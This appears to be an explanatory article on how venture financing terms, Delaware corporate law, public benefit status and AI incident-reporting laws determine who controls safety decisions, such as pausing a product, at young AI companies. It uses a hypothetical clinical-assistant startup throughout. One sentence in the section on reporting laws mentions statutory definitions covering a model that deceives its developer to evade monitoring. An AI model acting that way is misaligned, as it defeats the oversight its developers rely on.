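# Term sheet clauses that decide who controls safety choices at young AI companies

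## What a term sheet settles, and who decides safety questions without one

A term sheet summarizes the conditions on which investors will put money into a company. Venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young companies hoping to sell them at a large profit some years later, usually agree on one with the founders before lawyers draft the full contracts. Part of a term sheet concerns price, and much of the rest concerns control: who sits on the board, which actions need the investors' consent, who can force a sale, and how the stockholders would then divide the proceeds.

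At a company that builds products on artificial intelligence (AI), those clauses also affect safety. Someone must be able to pause a product that gives dangerous answers, refuse a customer whose plans look harmful, and publish a vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker could exploit). Each of these decisions can reduce revenue or cause delays, and both matter to investors. Yet the standard American model, the *Term Sheet for Series A Preferred Stock Financing* from the industry's trade body, the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), mentions none of them. Anyone who wants to know who could make, block or punish a safety decision has to work it out from clauses that lawyers wrote for other purposes.

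### How a startup raises money

Founders begin with common stock, and employees later receive shares or options of the same kind. Investors instead buy preferred stock, which carries payment priority and special votes and can convert into common stock. Bartlett (2023), in *Standardization and Innovation in Venture Capital Contracting*, explains why investors want it. If the company does well, the investor converts and takes a proportionate share of the proceeds. If it does badly, the investor keeps the preferred stock and collects a fixed sum, usually the amount invested, before common stockholders receive anything. Hron (2023), in *Negotiating Your First Term Sheet*, a lawyer's guide for founders, separates economic terms, which determine who gets the money, from control terms, which determine who makes the decisions. Hron says most of the bargaining consists of trading one kind for the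 other, so a founder who wins a high valuation may have given up some control to get it.

Startups raise money in rounds, called Series A, Series B and so on. Investors provide enough to reach the next milestone and can walk away if the company misses it. According to Weiss in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, each fund that leads a major round tends to take a board seat. A board that the founders once controlled becomes evenly split between founders and investors, often with a tie-breaking director whom both accept, and at later stages the investors may hold a majority. Investor control has become less common at the Series A stage. Bartlett cites research by Ewens and Malenko in which venture funds controlled the board after 37% of Series A rounds in 2002 but only 10% in 2017.

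Many startups first raise money on a SAFE, a "simple agreement for future equity", which the startup accelerator Y Combinator introduced in 2013. The two sides usually negotiate only the valuation cap, according to Y Combinator's *Download the Safe*. The cap is the highest company value that can be used to set the investor's price. The investor pays now and receives preferred stock when the company next sells some at a fixed valuation. Someone who pays $500,000 on a $10 million cap will get at least 5% of the company, before the new investors' money dilutes everyone.

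Until then the holder has almost no formal power. Section 5(c) of Y Combinator's *Safe (Simple Agreement for Future Equity)* (2023) gives the holder no vote for directors, no right to withhold consent from any corporate act, and no right to notice of meetings. If the company is sold before the SAFE converts, the holder ranks alongside preferred stockholders for repayment but has no say in whether the sale happens. A company that has raised money only on unmodified SAFEs can therefore pause its product without asking an investor. This changes at the first priced round, when the SAFEs convert into preferred stock and their holders sign the same contracts as the new investors.

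### An example company

A hypothetical company sells an AI assistant to clinics. Its board has five seats: two founders, two investor directors (whom the preferred stockholders have the right to elect) and one independent director whom the two sides chose jointly. Investors have paid $40 million for preferred stock that would amount to 40% of the company if converted. They will owe another $10 million when version 2 of the assistant launches. The company has $10 million in cash and spends $1.2 million a month.

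Preferred stock ordinarily votes as if already converted to common stock, so on these figures the investors have 40% of the votes when all stockholders vote together. They would lose if the common stockholders united against them, so their power has to come from something other than this vote. Not counting revenue, the cash lasts a little over eight months.

### From the term sheet to the binding documents

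After the two sides sign the term sheet, their lawyers turn it into five main documents and some smaller ones, and the clauses that matter for safety are spread among them. *Venture Financing Process* (2024), a guide by the law firm Gunderson Dettmer, describes each document.

| Document | What it does | Clauses that can reach a safety decision |
|---|---|---|
| Charter (certificate of incorporation) | Creates the share classes and their rights | Number of investor directors; protective provisions, the list of acts that need preferred stockholders' consent; liquidation preference, the sum they collect first in a sale |
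| Stock purchase agreement | Sells the shares and records the company's statements about itself | Tranches, the parts of an investment that investors pay only at a date or milestone |
| Investors' rights agreement | Gives investors information and a right to buy into later rounds | Acts that need an investor director's vote |
| Voting agreement | Commits stockholders to vote in agreed ways | Who fills each board seat; the drag-along right, a promise to support a sale that named groups have approved |
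| Right of first refusal and co-sale agreement | Restricts founders' sales of their own shares | Seldom any |
| Side letters | Give one investor extra rights | Board observers, notice duties, special votes |

Only the charter is filed with a government agency, according to *NVCA Forms*, a summary by the law firm Gesmer. An outside assessor can get it without the company's help and learn how many directors the investors elect and which acts they can veto. The charter will not include the example company's $10 million milestone, and probably not a drag-along right, because those are in private contracts. Side letters are even harder to find. Gunderson Dettmer warns that a company may have to disclose some of them to its other investors and can run into trouble if it does not.

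Most of a term sheet is not legally binding. In the August 2020 NVCA model, the exception is a clause on exclusivity and confidentiality. It bars the company from seeking money elsewhere for an agreed number of days, and from disclosing the terms except to certain people, including employees, stockholders, directors, lawyers and accountants. A founder may therefore show the draft to the company's own safety staff, but showing it to an outside safety assessor would require the investors' consent, which they may not unreasonably withhold.

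Parties to a "non-binding" term sheet may still have enforceable duties. The same clause commits both sides to work towards closing in good faith, and a footnote in the model cites *SIGA v. PharmAthene*, a 2013 Delaware Supreme Court decision. The parties in that case had agreed to negotiate in good faith in line with a term sheet. The court enforced that duty even though the sheet was unsigned and every page was marked "Non Binding Terms".

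A signed term sheet also constrains the parties in practice. Hron observes that both sides can and often do reopen terms after signing, but that whoever wants a change has to justify it. A founder who wants the chief executive to be free to pause the product without anyone's consent is better off raising it at the term sheet stage, because the same request looks like a retreat from the deal once the full drafts arrive.

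*Standardization and Innovation in Venture Capital Contracting* (Bartlett, 2026) suggests that knowledge of the NVCA model carries over well to real companies. The study searched nearly 5,000 Series A charters for stock phrases common to every edition of the NVCA text and found them in 84% of charters filed in 2022, up from 2% in 2004. Weiss cites 85%, the figure in the working paper. The published version attributes much of the rise to six large law firms. According to the working paper, those firms advised the company in nearly 60% of American venture financings of $1 million or more in 2021.

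These figures cover only first major rounds through 2022. They also measure use of a template, and companies that use it can still agree to different terms because it is full of brackets and alternatives. The companies' stock structures have also grown less uniform. In 2004, 83% of the charters authorized just one class of common stock and one series of preferred; by 2022 only 4% did, mostly because seed investors had come in earlier on SAFEs and similar instruments. A reader should expect several series of preferred stock and check which of them votes on what.

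The template also changes. NVCA (2025) announced revisions to five documents in October 2025, including new mechanics for tranches, and NVCA (2026) announced revisions to seven on November 16, 2026. It is most useful to compare a company's charter with the edition that was current when its round closed. Where the charter differs from that edition, somebody probably bargained for the change.

### Who decides when no clause applies

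Delaware law is the relevant default, since every 2022 charter in Bartlett's sample came from that state. Under section 141(a) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the board manages the company's business or directs those who do, unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise. The law grants the chief executive no comparable power. Section 142 leaves officers' duties to the bylaws, which are the company's internal rules, and to board resolutions. A chief executive therefore runs the company from day to day on authority the board has delegated and can usually take back.

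*The Delaware Way*, a guide on the state's website, describes long-term plans and the hiring and firing of executives as decisions for the board, with directors necessarily relying on subordinates for much else. The statute does not define the boundary between the two. In the example company, turning away one clinic is plainly daily business. Publishing a vulnerability would probably fall to the head of security and the chief executive. Pausing the company's main product affects its strategy, so the directors would expect to be told, but a chief executive who paused it at midnight and told them in the morning might be well within the usual delegation. Nobody can be sure without reading the bylaws and the board's resolutions, which the term sheet does not include. To settle this in advance, the board can pass a resolution that names who may order a pause, how long it may last, and when the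 directors must meet.

If the question does reach the board, the default rules require three of five directors for a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. A pause therefore needs three votes if all five directors attend, but only two if three attend. Directors can meet by telephone, which helps in an emergency. Acting by email without a meeting requires all five to consent, so one reluctant director can hold up a decision that would have passed on a call.

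### Five routes from a clause to a safety decision

A financing clause can change this default in five ways. It can let investors' nominees make the decision, or it can let investors veto it, replace the person who makes it, withhold money, or sell the company.

The board makes the decision by vote. If every director in the example attends, neither the two investor directors nor the two founders can order or end a pause alone, so the independent director decides whenever the two sides disagree. Weiss doubts that such directors are very independent, because they keep their seats only as long as the founders and investors want them to, and their job is to settle disputes among people who all want a profit. Seat counts can also be misleading, because Delaware allows a charter to give some directors more votes than others.

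A veto, by contrast, only lets its holder block an action. Investors whose consent the company needs before it borrows money cannot use that right to order a pause or directly forbid one, but they can refuse the loan that would have funded the company during the pause. Some vetoes bear more directly on a pause. The NVCA model offers investor directors an optional veto over the company's exit from a line of business, and a long enough pause might count as an exit.

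Three directors can dismiss a chief executive who refuses to relaunch, without changing which position has formal authority over the decision. A chief executive who knows this may never call the pause. Directors are harder to remove. Where the charter lets a class of stock elect a director, only that class can remove the director without cause, so the common stockholders cannot use their 60% of the votes to remove the two investor directors without cause.

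The example company is most exposed to investors' influence through its need for money. If a pause delays the launch of version 2 beyond the eight months or so that its cash will last, the $10 million will come too late to save it. *Breaking Down the October 2, 2025 NVCA Updates*, a commentary by the law firm Foley, raises almost the same case, including the questions of who decides whether a "version 2.0" has launched and what happens if the investors' own approval rights prevent the launch. Investors can also withhold money without any clause by declining to join the next round. Weiss counts control over capital, computing power and knowledge among the informal levers that can outweigh formal rights. The documents therefore give only a minimum estimate of investors' influence over safety, and that influence may be much greater at a company that will soon need cash.

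Once a sale of the company closes, the buyer chooses the directors, and they can lift a pause that the old board imposed. A drag-along right commits stockholders to vote for a sale that the groups named in the clause approve, even if they would rather keep the company independent. The NVCA model requires the consent of the preferred stockholders. It puts the consent of the board and of employees who hold common stock in brackets, for the parties to keep or strike out.

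## What the law requires and what it leaves to directors

Investors and founders can bargain over who makes a safety decision, but the law sets some rules for how to make it. Delaware law imposes duties on every director, whoever appointed them, and several newer statutes require certain companies to report dangerous events to the authorities. No clause in a term sheet can remove these duties, so they are worth identifying first. There are fewer of them than a newcomer might expect, and they leave directors a great deal of freedom.

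### What directors owe the company

Directors of a Delaware corporation owe it a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and a court finds a breach only if they were grossly negligent. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the corporation and its stockholders, not for themselves or whoever put them on the board. A director nominated by an investment fund therefore owes the same duties as a founder on the board, and may not vote to end a pause merely because the fund wants a quick sale. But an investor acting as a stockholder may generally consider only its own interests when it refuses consent under a protective provision, unless it controls the company.

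Judges rarely examine whether a decision was wise. Under the business judgment rule, they presume that informed directors without a conflict of interest acted in good faith. According to Weiss, a stockholder can overcome that presumption only by showing that the directors meant harm, knowingly neglected their duties, or did something so irrational that it wasted the company's assets. A charter may also free directors from paying damages for breaching their duty of care, though not for disloyalty or bad faith.

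Delaware courts require directors to try to maximize the corporation's value over the long term for its stockholders, and allow them to consider other people's interests only as a means to that end (quoted in Greco and Guarnera, 2026, *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*). Directors therefore do not have to take every dollar on offer. Weiss argues that safety fits easily within this standard, because unsafe AI can bring bad publicity, lawsuits and action by regulators. A young company with little cash is especially vulnerable to all three.

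Suppose the example company finds that its assistant sometimes recommends the wrong dose of a drug, and that a fix will take three months, during which the company will spend $3.6 million. Investors paid $40 million for 40% of the company, so it is worth roughly $100 million. If the directors see a 5% chance that a serious injury would destroy the company, the pause protects $5 million of expected value. The law does not require this calculation, and the estimate could be badly wrong, but the business judgment rule would still protect directors who studied the error reports and honestly reached that view. In most cases, it would also protect directors who studied the same reports and kept the product running.

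An investor director's legal position is weaker if a decision would move money between preferred and common stockholders. Delaware's business court, the Court of Chancery, examined this conflict in *Trados* (2013).

### When directors disclaim profit

Directors who say openly that profit is not their aim have less protection. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), eBay owned about 28% of Craigslist, a classified-advertising site. The site's two controlling stockholders, who were also directors, adopted a poison pill, which dilutes a stockholder who buys shares beyond a set limit. They said it would preserve the site's community-minded culture after their deaths. The Court of Chancery struck down the pill, holding that directors of a for-profit corporation could not defend a policy that admittedly sought not to maximize the company's economic value for stockholders.

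*AI Governance*, an essay by the venture fund Variant, concludes from this case that directors of an ordinary corporation may not put a mission ahead of stockholders' returns. That summarizes the principle fairly, but the dispute was narrower. eBay was challenging measures aimed at its own stake, including a poison pill, and Delaware courts examine such defenses more closely than everyday business decisions. The ruling did not make Craigslist charge for the advertisements it carried free. A decision to pause a medical product is more like Craigslist's decision to carry free advertisements than its decision to adopt a poison pill.

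The case affects what directors should write down. They have a strong defense if the minutes connect a pause to clinics' trust, possible lawsuits and later sales. Minutes that say the company will give up money for humanity's sake, with no expected benefit to stockholders, would help a plaintiff who relied on *eBay*. The stated reasons must also be true, since Weiss warns that misleading investors about how managers weigh safety against profit can be securities fraud.

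Directors lose much of this latitude when they sell control of the company. Under *Revlon* (1986), the board of an ordinary corporation must then seek the highest value reasonably available to stockholders, who will no longer have a long-term stake. If two buyers offered cash for the example company, its directors generally could not accept the lower bid in return for that buyer's promise to keep an unsafe feature switched off.

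### The duty to watch for critical risks

Directors are much less free to remain ignorant. In *Caremark* (1996), the Court of Chancery said that they must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that informs them about the company's compliance with the law. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court said that directors breach their duty of loyalty if they fail to set up any such system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it. A charter cannot excuse directors from paying damages for either breach.

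*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) applied this duty to product safety. Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The company halted production, ran short of cash and accepted an investment that diluted its existing stockholders. One of them sued, alleging that the board had no food-safety committee, no process requiring managers to report to it on safety, and no regular time for discussing the subject. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed, reasoning that managers' dealings with inspectors and regulations did not excuse the board from monitoring a risk that was "mission critical" to a company with a single line of products.

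A company that sells only a clinical assistant similarly depends on one product's safety. Its directors would be wise to schedule regular safety reports, name the person who must bring them urgent news, and record what they discussed. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers have a related duty to watch for serious problems in their own areas and report them upward. A head of security who discovers a dangerous flaw should therefore not keep it from the chief executive or the board.

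Plaintiffs seldom win these cases, and the duty may be narrower for software companies than for food companies. Hackers had used SolarWinds' software to break into its customers' networks, but in 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against the company's directors. The court accepted that cybersecurity was critical to the business, but the plaintiffs had not shown that the company broke the law or that the directors acted in bad faith. Few laws yet set specific safety standards for AI products, so a board that monitors risks poorly may escape liability for the same reason. The duty also leaves a board that monitors risks well free to decide against a pause.

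### What public benefit status changes

A company can widen the interests its directors serve by becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC). The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a PBC's charter to name at least one specific benefit to people other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders. Section 365 requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit. If the example company's charter named safe medical advice as its benefit, the directors could pause the assistant to protect patients without arguing that the pause would eventually pay for itself.

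Section 365 also protects directors by treating them as having met their duties if their decision was informed and disinterested and was "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock does not by itself give a PBC director a conflict of interest over how to strike the balance, unless it would at an ordinary corporation.

Few people can sue to enforce the balance, because plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares or, at a listed company, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth of stock. Directors owe no duty to the patients or clinics that the charter is meant to benefit. Safety staff who hold only unexercised options cannot sue because they do not yet own shares. The investors in the example company easily meet the threshold, but they may be more inclined to complain that the board gave too much weight to safety. At least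 every two years, the company must send stockholders a statement on its progress towards the benefit, but it need not publish the statement unless its charter or bylaws require it.

Stockholders can also remove PBC status. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026) notes that Delaware repealed its supermajority requirement for such conversions in 2020. Now the board proposes an ordinary charter amendment, and holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock must approve it. The example company's investors have 40% of the votes, so with the board's support they would need common stockholders with a little over 10% of the votes to join them. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, registered as a PBC in Nevada in 2023 and had dropped the status by May 2024, according to Variant.

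Founders can write a higher threshold into the charter. Few have done so, even at large companies. Variant cites a 2024 study by Jens Dammann, who found that only four of the 19 PBCs on American stock markets required a heightened vote to weaken their mission. Such a clause should also cover mergers and moves to another state. The charter of The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, had a two-thirds voting requirement that did not mention reincorporation, and the Court of Chancery let the company move to Nevada on a simple majority.

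### How much that protection is worth

Weiss concludes that alternative legal forms such as the PBC add "at best, marginal" value. Directors of an ordinary corporation can already justify most safety measures as good for long-term value, and the business judgment rule makes that justification hard to challenge. Stockholders can also promise in advance not to sue over particular decisions. Venture investors have another reason not to sue founders, because a reputation for doing so would lose them future deals. Startup disputes that reach court usually concern financings and sales, where the money at stake is easier to see than in a decision about a product feature.

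Weiss doubts that PBC status does much to restrain directors who neglect safety, either. Nobody had reported a Delaware suit to enforce a PBC's mission, and the statute would protect directors' judgment in such a suit. A company that wants a firmer commitment can give chosen stockholders a veto over safety decisions without becoming a PBC. It can put the veto in its charter or in a contract. The *Moelis* ruling cast doubt on such contracts, but a law passed later in 2024 allows them.

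The best counterargument starts with the sale of a company, where an ordinary board has the least freedom. In July 2026 the Court of Chancery decided *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, its first written ruling on what directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) owe stockholders in a change of control. MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, was about to fall below the $17 million in cash that its loan agreements required. Two lenders offered $20 million of new financing on terms that would also let them convert about $109 million of existing debt into stock. Full conversion would raise their stake from roughly 25% to 85%. The price was $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 in MPower's 2021 round.

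Holders of more than half the stock demanded a vote on the deal, and the chief executive and the company's lawyers recommended one. A committee of three independent directors approved the deal without a vote, and stockholders sued. The court dismissed the case. It held that *Revlon*'s duty to maximize price does not bind directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC), because pursuing only the highest price would contradict the balancing that section 365 requires. A PBC board choosing between two buyers may therefore weigh their safety commitments as well as their bids.

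Gibson Dunn advises against reading too much into the decision. The plaintiffs had conceded that the committee members were independent, and had not requested the company's internal records before suing. The court left open whether it would review the reasonableness of a PBC board's balancing in a future sale, and a higher court could still disagree with its reasoning. Gibson Dunn, like Greco and Guarnera, recommends that PBC boards record how they considered all three interests.

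PBC status also makes it easier for directors to be candid about their reasons. Weiss's case for the ordinary corporation depends on a link between safety and eventual profit, and Weiss accepts that a promise not to sue would not protect directors who deliberately sacrificed stockholders' wealth. But sometimes directors want a pause because patients could be hurt, even though the company would probably never pay for the harm. PBC directors can record that reason in the minutes.

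This makes the status worth having for a company that expects to face a sale or a costly choice of that kind, but it offers little to an outsider who wants assurance that the board will act safely. The directors in *Drakes Landing* used the statute to defend a rescue that handed control to lenders, although most stockholders objected. Directors who lifted a pause to save a company from bankruptcy could invoke the same protection if they had first considered the patients.

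### Reporting duties that investors cannot waive

The law requires some disclosures whatever the board or the investors prefer. Three laws are especially relevant to AI companies, and their coverage differs sharply. The table shows the law as of December 2026.

| Law | Who must report | Event and deadline | Effect on a small company |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act; reporting rules apply from September 11, 2026 | Makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | Vulnerability under active attack, or severe security incident: early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 | Applies at any size, though small firms face no fine for missing the 24-hour deadline |
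| California's SB 53; in force since January 1, 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | Critical safety incident: 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Applies only if it trained such a model; civil penalties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| New York's RAISE Act; in force from January 1, 2027 | Developers above the same computing threshold, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Critical safety incident: 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Same limits as in California |

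The European law is the most likely to apply to a small company. It covers products with digital elements, such as an app that a clinic installs, and the remote processing those products need to work. It generally doesn't cover services that customers use only through a browser, and it excludes medical devices covered by the EU's separate device regulations. The example company would have to determine which of these categories its assistant belongs to before selling it in Europe.

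The American laws almost certainly do not apply to the example company. At an assumed 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second for each chip, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost nearly $140 million, more than three times what investors have paid in. It is less clear whether the laws cover a company that adapts another developer's model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer by the computing power the developer itself used, which suggests that light adaptation does not count. But it also includes later fine-tuning, along with the original training run, when measuring the computing power used for a model, so a company that modifies a very large model should take legal advice.

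Even a covered developer would not have to report most product failures, such as a wrong dose that injured one patient, because both states define a critical safety incident narrowly. Their definitions include theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) or loss of control over a model, if either causes death or injury. They also include harm from a catastrophe, which the laws define as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and cases where a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

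A developer above the computing threshold but below $500 million in revenue must report but faces no civil penalty for failing to do so. Its directors still cannot safely ignore the duty, because under Delaware law directors who knowingly cause a corporation to break the law breach their duty of loyalty, even if the violation is profitable. Larger developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it, and both states can fine them if they don't follow it. If a developer commits in its framework to pausing deployment at a stated level of risk, its board no longer has full discretion over whether to pause.

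These rules may change. Davis Polk (2026) reported that New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026), last verified on November 10, still listed January 1, 2027 as the effective date. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) noted in March that the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government, but investors have no equivalent power to set it aside.

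### Reporting, whistleblowing and publishing

Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not punish employees responsible for managing critical safety risks for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. It also may not use a contract to prevent these disclosures. If an employee shows that such a disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. These protections apply even to frontier developers below the revenue threshold.

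Staff at smaller companies must rely on more general laws. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees of any company who tell a government agency or a superior about what they reasonably believe is a violation of law. The RAISE Act, as set out in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has no whistleblower section, but New York's Labor Law already protects workers who report illegal conduct or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, usually after trying to raise it with their employer.

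None of these laws gives the company or its staff a general right to publish. California and New York exempt critical incident reports from their public-records laws. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report to a national cybersecurity team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to warn affected users. From December 11, 2027, manufacturers must also publish information about vulnerabilities once they have released a fix, although they may wait until users have had a chance to install it.

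The company can therefore usually choose whether to publish a flaw. Its managers should first check what it has promised investors and customers about confidentiality. Despite those promises, the company must still make any report the law requires, but publishing voluntarily could breach a contract.

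## Board seats, and who can replace the chief executive

The example company's chief executive can probably switch off the assistant overnight, but the pause will last only as long as the board allows it. Three of the five directors can order a relaunch, or replace the chief executive with someone who will choose to relaunch. To judge how secure a pause is, a reader needs to know who appointed each director and who can remove them.

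### Who fills each seat

The voting agreement determines who fills each seat. Suppose the example company used the standard template, NVCA's *[Amended and Restated] Voting Agreement* (2025). In this example, one founder sits on the board as chief executive and the other holds a seat for the common stock.

| Seat | Who chooses the director | Who can remove the director without cause | What happens if circumstances change |
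|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | Founders and other large common stockholders who still work at the company, by majority of their shares | The same group | If none of them still works there, the common stockholders elect someone under the charter |
| Chief executive | Whoever holds the job gets the seat | A board majority, by dismissing the chief executive | The seat passes to the next chief executive |
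| Two investor directors | One named fund for each seat | That fund | The fund loses the right if its holding falls below an agreed level |
| Independent | The other four directors, who must all agree | Any three of those four | The seat stays empty until all four agree on a successor |

Delaware law also lets the holders of a majority of all voting shares remove a director for serious wrongdoing ("for cause"), whichever class appointed that director. The template lets the parties choose whether to promise not to use that power.

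Suppose the chief executive pauses the assistant and the two investor directors move to dismiss him. Both founders vote against the motion, since a chief executive who is a director can ordinarily vote on it. The vote is tied at two, so the independent director decides whether the chief executive keeps his job.

Dismissing the chief executive also changes the board. The stockholders must promptly vote him off it and elect his successor, whom the same three directors can choose. The investor directors and the new chief executive then have three votes, so they can relaunch even if the independent director later comes to think the pause was right. The new chief executive owes the company the same duties as any other director, but would know that the previous one was dismissed over the pause.

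The dismissed founder also loses any say over the remaining founder's seat, because the template counts only the shares of people who still work at the company. He may lose stock too, because NVCA's model term sheet has an optional right to buy back founders' unvested shares, which they must stay at the company to keep. If he held 20% of the company and half of that was unvested, the buyback would raise the investors' share of the votes from 40% to about 44%.

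Another optional clause in that term sheet requires at least one investor director to approve hiring or firing executives. It makes a careful founder harder to dismiss only if the investors agree with the founder. If a later chief executive refused to pause a dangerous product, the other directors could not replace that person without an investor director's vote.

### Recounting after a new round

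If another fund leads the next round and takes a seat, the board will have two founders, three investor directors and one independent. With all six present, a motion needs four votes to pass. The investor directors and the independent can still order a relaunch or dismiss the chief executive. The founders and the independent have only three votes, which is enough to block a motion but not to pass one.

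The result of a tie depends on what the board is voting on. If a pause needs the board's approval, a three-three vote leaves the assistant running. But if the chief executive has the authority to pause it and has already done so, a three-three vote on relaunching it leaves it off.

Attendance also matters more. The default quorum for six seats is four directors. If one founder misses the meeting, the three investor directors can outvote the other founder and the independent. The bylaws can require a larger quorum. Some investors ask for a rule that there is no quorum without their director, which would let them delay a vote by staying away. Founders can ask for the same protection.

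Adding a seventh seat for a second independent director would restore part of the old balance. The investor directors would then need the vote of one independent, while the founders would need the votes of both. The founders would do better if an earlier fund gave up its seat, or if the new fund agreed to send an observer instead of a director.

Founders can refuse to create the new seat, but they may lose the investment. An amendment to the voting agreement could also change the existing seats. In *Kim v. FemtoMetrix* (2025), the Court of Chancery allowed an amendment that changed one stockholder's right to designate a director without that stockholder's consent, because the agreement's terms permitted it. NVCA's template protects the founder's seat with a specific consent requirement but has no such requirement for the independent's seat. It also does not require the founders' consent to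 amendments that do not directly apply to their rights. Since the directors choose the independent, investors could argue that a new method of choosing one falls within that exception. A sentence requiring the founders' consent to such a change would prevent this argument.

### Do independent directors lean towards investors?

Under the template, either side can reject a candidate for the independent seat. NVCA's term sheet mentions another method, which requires approval from a majority of the common stock held by employees and a majority of the preferred stock. Neither method guarantees that the director will stay neutral after joining.

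The legal scholars Jesse Fried and Mira Ganor argued in 2006 that many independent directors favor investors. *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle* (Ewens and Malenko, 2025) draws on their work. Venture investors know far more potential directors than most founders do, so founders tend to accept their suggestions. A director who cooperates with investors can hope that the fund will recommend them for other boards or make them a partner. Most founders have nothing comparable to offer. Fried and Ganor concluded that investors effectively control more boards than a count of seats suggests.

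Broughman (2008), in *Independent Directors and Board Control in Venture Finance*, models the independent director as an arbitrator who chooses between one proposal from the founders and one from the investors. Say the founders want to pause the assistant for six months, the investors want no pause, and the independent director prefers three months. If the founders propose six months and the investors propose one, the independent director picks one, because it is closer to three. If the founders had proposed four, the independent director would have picked four. Each side gains by moving towards the independent director's preference, until both propose three months. Neither side can credibly threaten the other with an extreme outcome, which makes it safer for the founders to commit years of work and for the investors to commit money.

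Broughman thinks that requiring both sides to agree on the independent director helps keep either side from controlling the seat. *The Role of Independent Directors in Startup Firms* (Broughman, 2010) adds evidence from Silicon Valley companies, which used several methods to find someone unbiased.

The model fits decisions that leave room for compromise, such as how long a pause should last, better than a vote on whether to dismiss the chief executive. Broughman acknowledges that where there are only two options, one side gets its way. The model also defines the best outcome as whatever maximizes the company's monetary returns plus the founder's private satisfaction, so harm to patients counts only if it affects one of those. A perfectly neutral independent director could therefore settle on a compromise that suits the founders and the investors but is too dangerous for the clinics.

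Ewens and Malenko offer some support for Broughman. They found that independent directors who joined before investors controlled the board were less likely than later ones to have worked with either the investors or the executives. About a quarter of all independents were former entrepreneurs, who tended to join early and might sympathize with founders. Boards were also more likely to include an independent when founders had more reason to fear being replaced. When a first round included an investor who had replaced chief executives unusually often, the chance was 7.5 percentage points higher, against an average of 37%.

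These findings suggest that founders and investors want a mediator, but they do not show how the mediator votes. Fried and Ganor are partly concerned about favors that a director hopes to receive later, which a search for past connections would miss. Before agreeing to a candidate, founders should ask which other boards the person sits on, who arranged those seats, and whether the fund has discussed any future role.

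### Committees, observers and what reaches the fund

A board can delegate most of its powers to a committee, so a safety decision may need fewer votes than it would at a full board meeting. On the six-seat board, a safety committee of one founder, one investor director and the independent could order a pause by two votes to one, even though the founders and the independent could not pass the same motion at a full meeting. The full board could still abolish the committee by an ordinary majority. NVCA's term sheet includes an optional right for investors to have a director on every committee. NVCA has since published optional charter wording that makes an exception for matters in which that director has a conflict of interest.

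An observer attends board meetings and receives the papers but has no vote and does not count towards the quorum. Funds too small to get a seat often accept this role. Observers do not owe the company a director's duties, so the company needs a contract to keep them from repeating what they hear. The contract should also let the company exclude them when it takes legal advice or discusses an unpatched vulnerability. Observers can still influence directors by speaking, and founders can use this too. Giving the head of safety a standing invitation would let the directors hear about dangerous faults from the person who found them, without changing who votes.

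An investor director usually works for the fund, which will want to know what happens at meetings. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), the Court of Chancery held that a stockholder that designates a director as its representative is generally entitled to the same information as the director. The company can limit this by agreement in advance, or by openly forming a committee without the director once the company's interests and the director's conflict. Otherwise, the fund will probably soon learn whatever managers tell the board.

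That is a problem if the fund also owns part of a competitor, or of a clinic chain that uses the assistant. The directors need to know how serious a vulnerability is and when a fix will be ready, but they rarely need instructions for exploiting it. The fund may also react by pressing for a sale. Corporate Board Member's *VC Funds Face Risk Appointing Representatives To Board* says the director's two loyalties conflict most when a company is neither a clear success nor a failure, because the fund may prefer to cut its losses. A long pause could put a promising company in that position.

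### How control changes over successive rounds

The example company's board is typical for its age. Ewens and Malenko combined regulatory filings with a commercial database to follow 7,780 American startups between 2002 and 2017. After the second financing, the median board had two executives, two investor directors and one independent.

A board counted as controlled by investors if investor directors held more than half the seats, or exactly half while executives held fewer. When neither side had control, decisions usually depended on an independent director's vote. After the first round, executives controlled 48% of boards, investors controlled 20%, and the two sides shared control of the other 32%. After the second round, shared control was the most common arrangement, at 36%. By the fourth, investors controlled 62%. Under this definition, the example company moves from shared to investor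 control when the third investor director joins.

Control rarely moved back. When a board under shared control changed category from one financing year to the next, investors gained control 85% of the time. Dilution of the founders' stock explains only part of this shift, because investors still gained control over time when Ewens and Malenko accounted for ownership. A safety promise that depends on the board's support is therefore likely to weaken as the company raises more money, even if nobody intends that.

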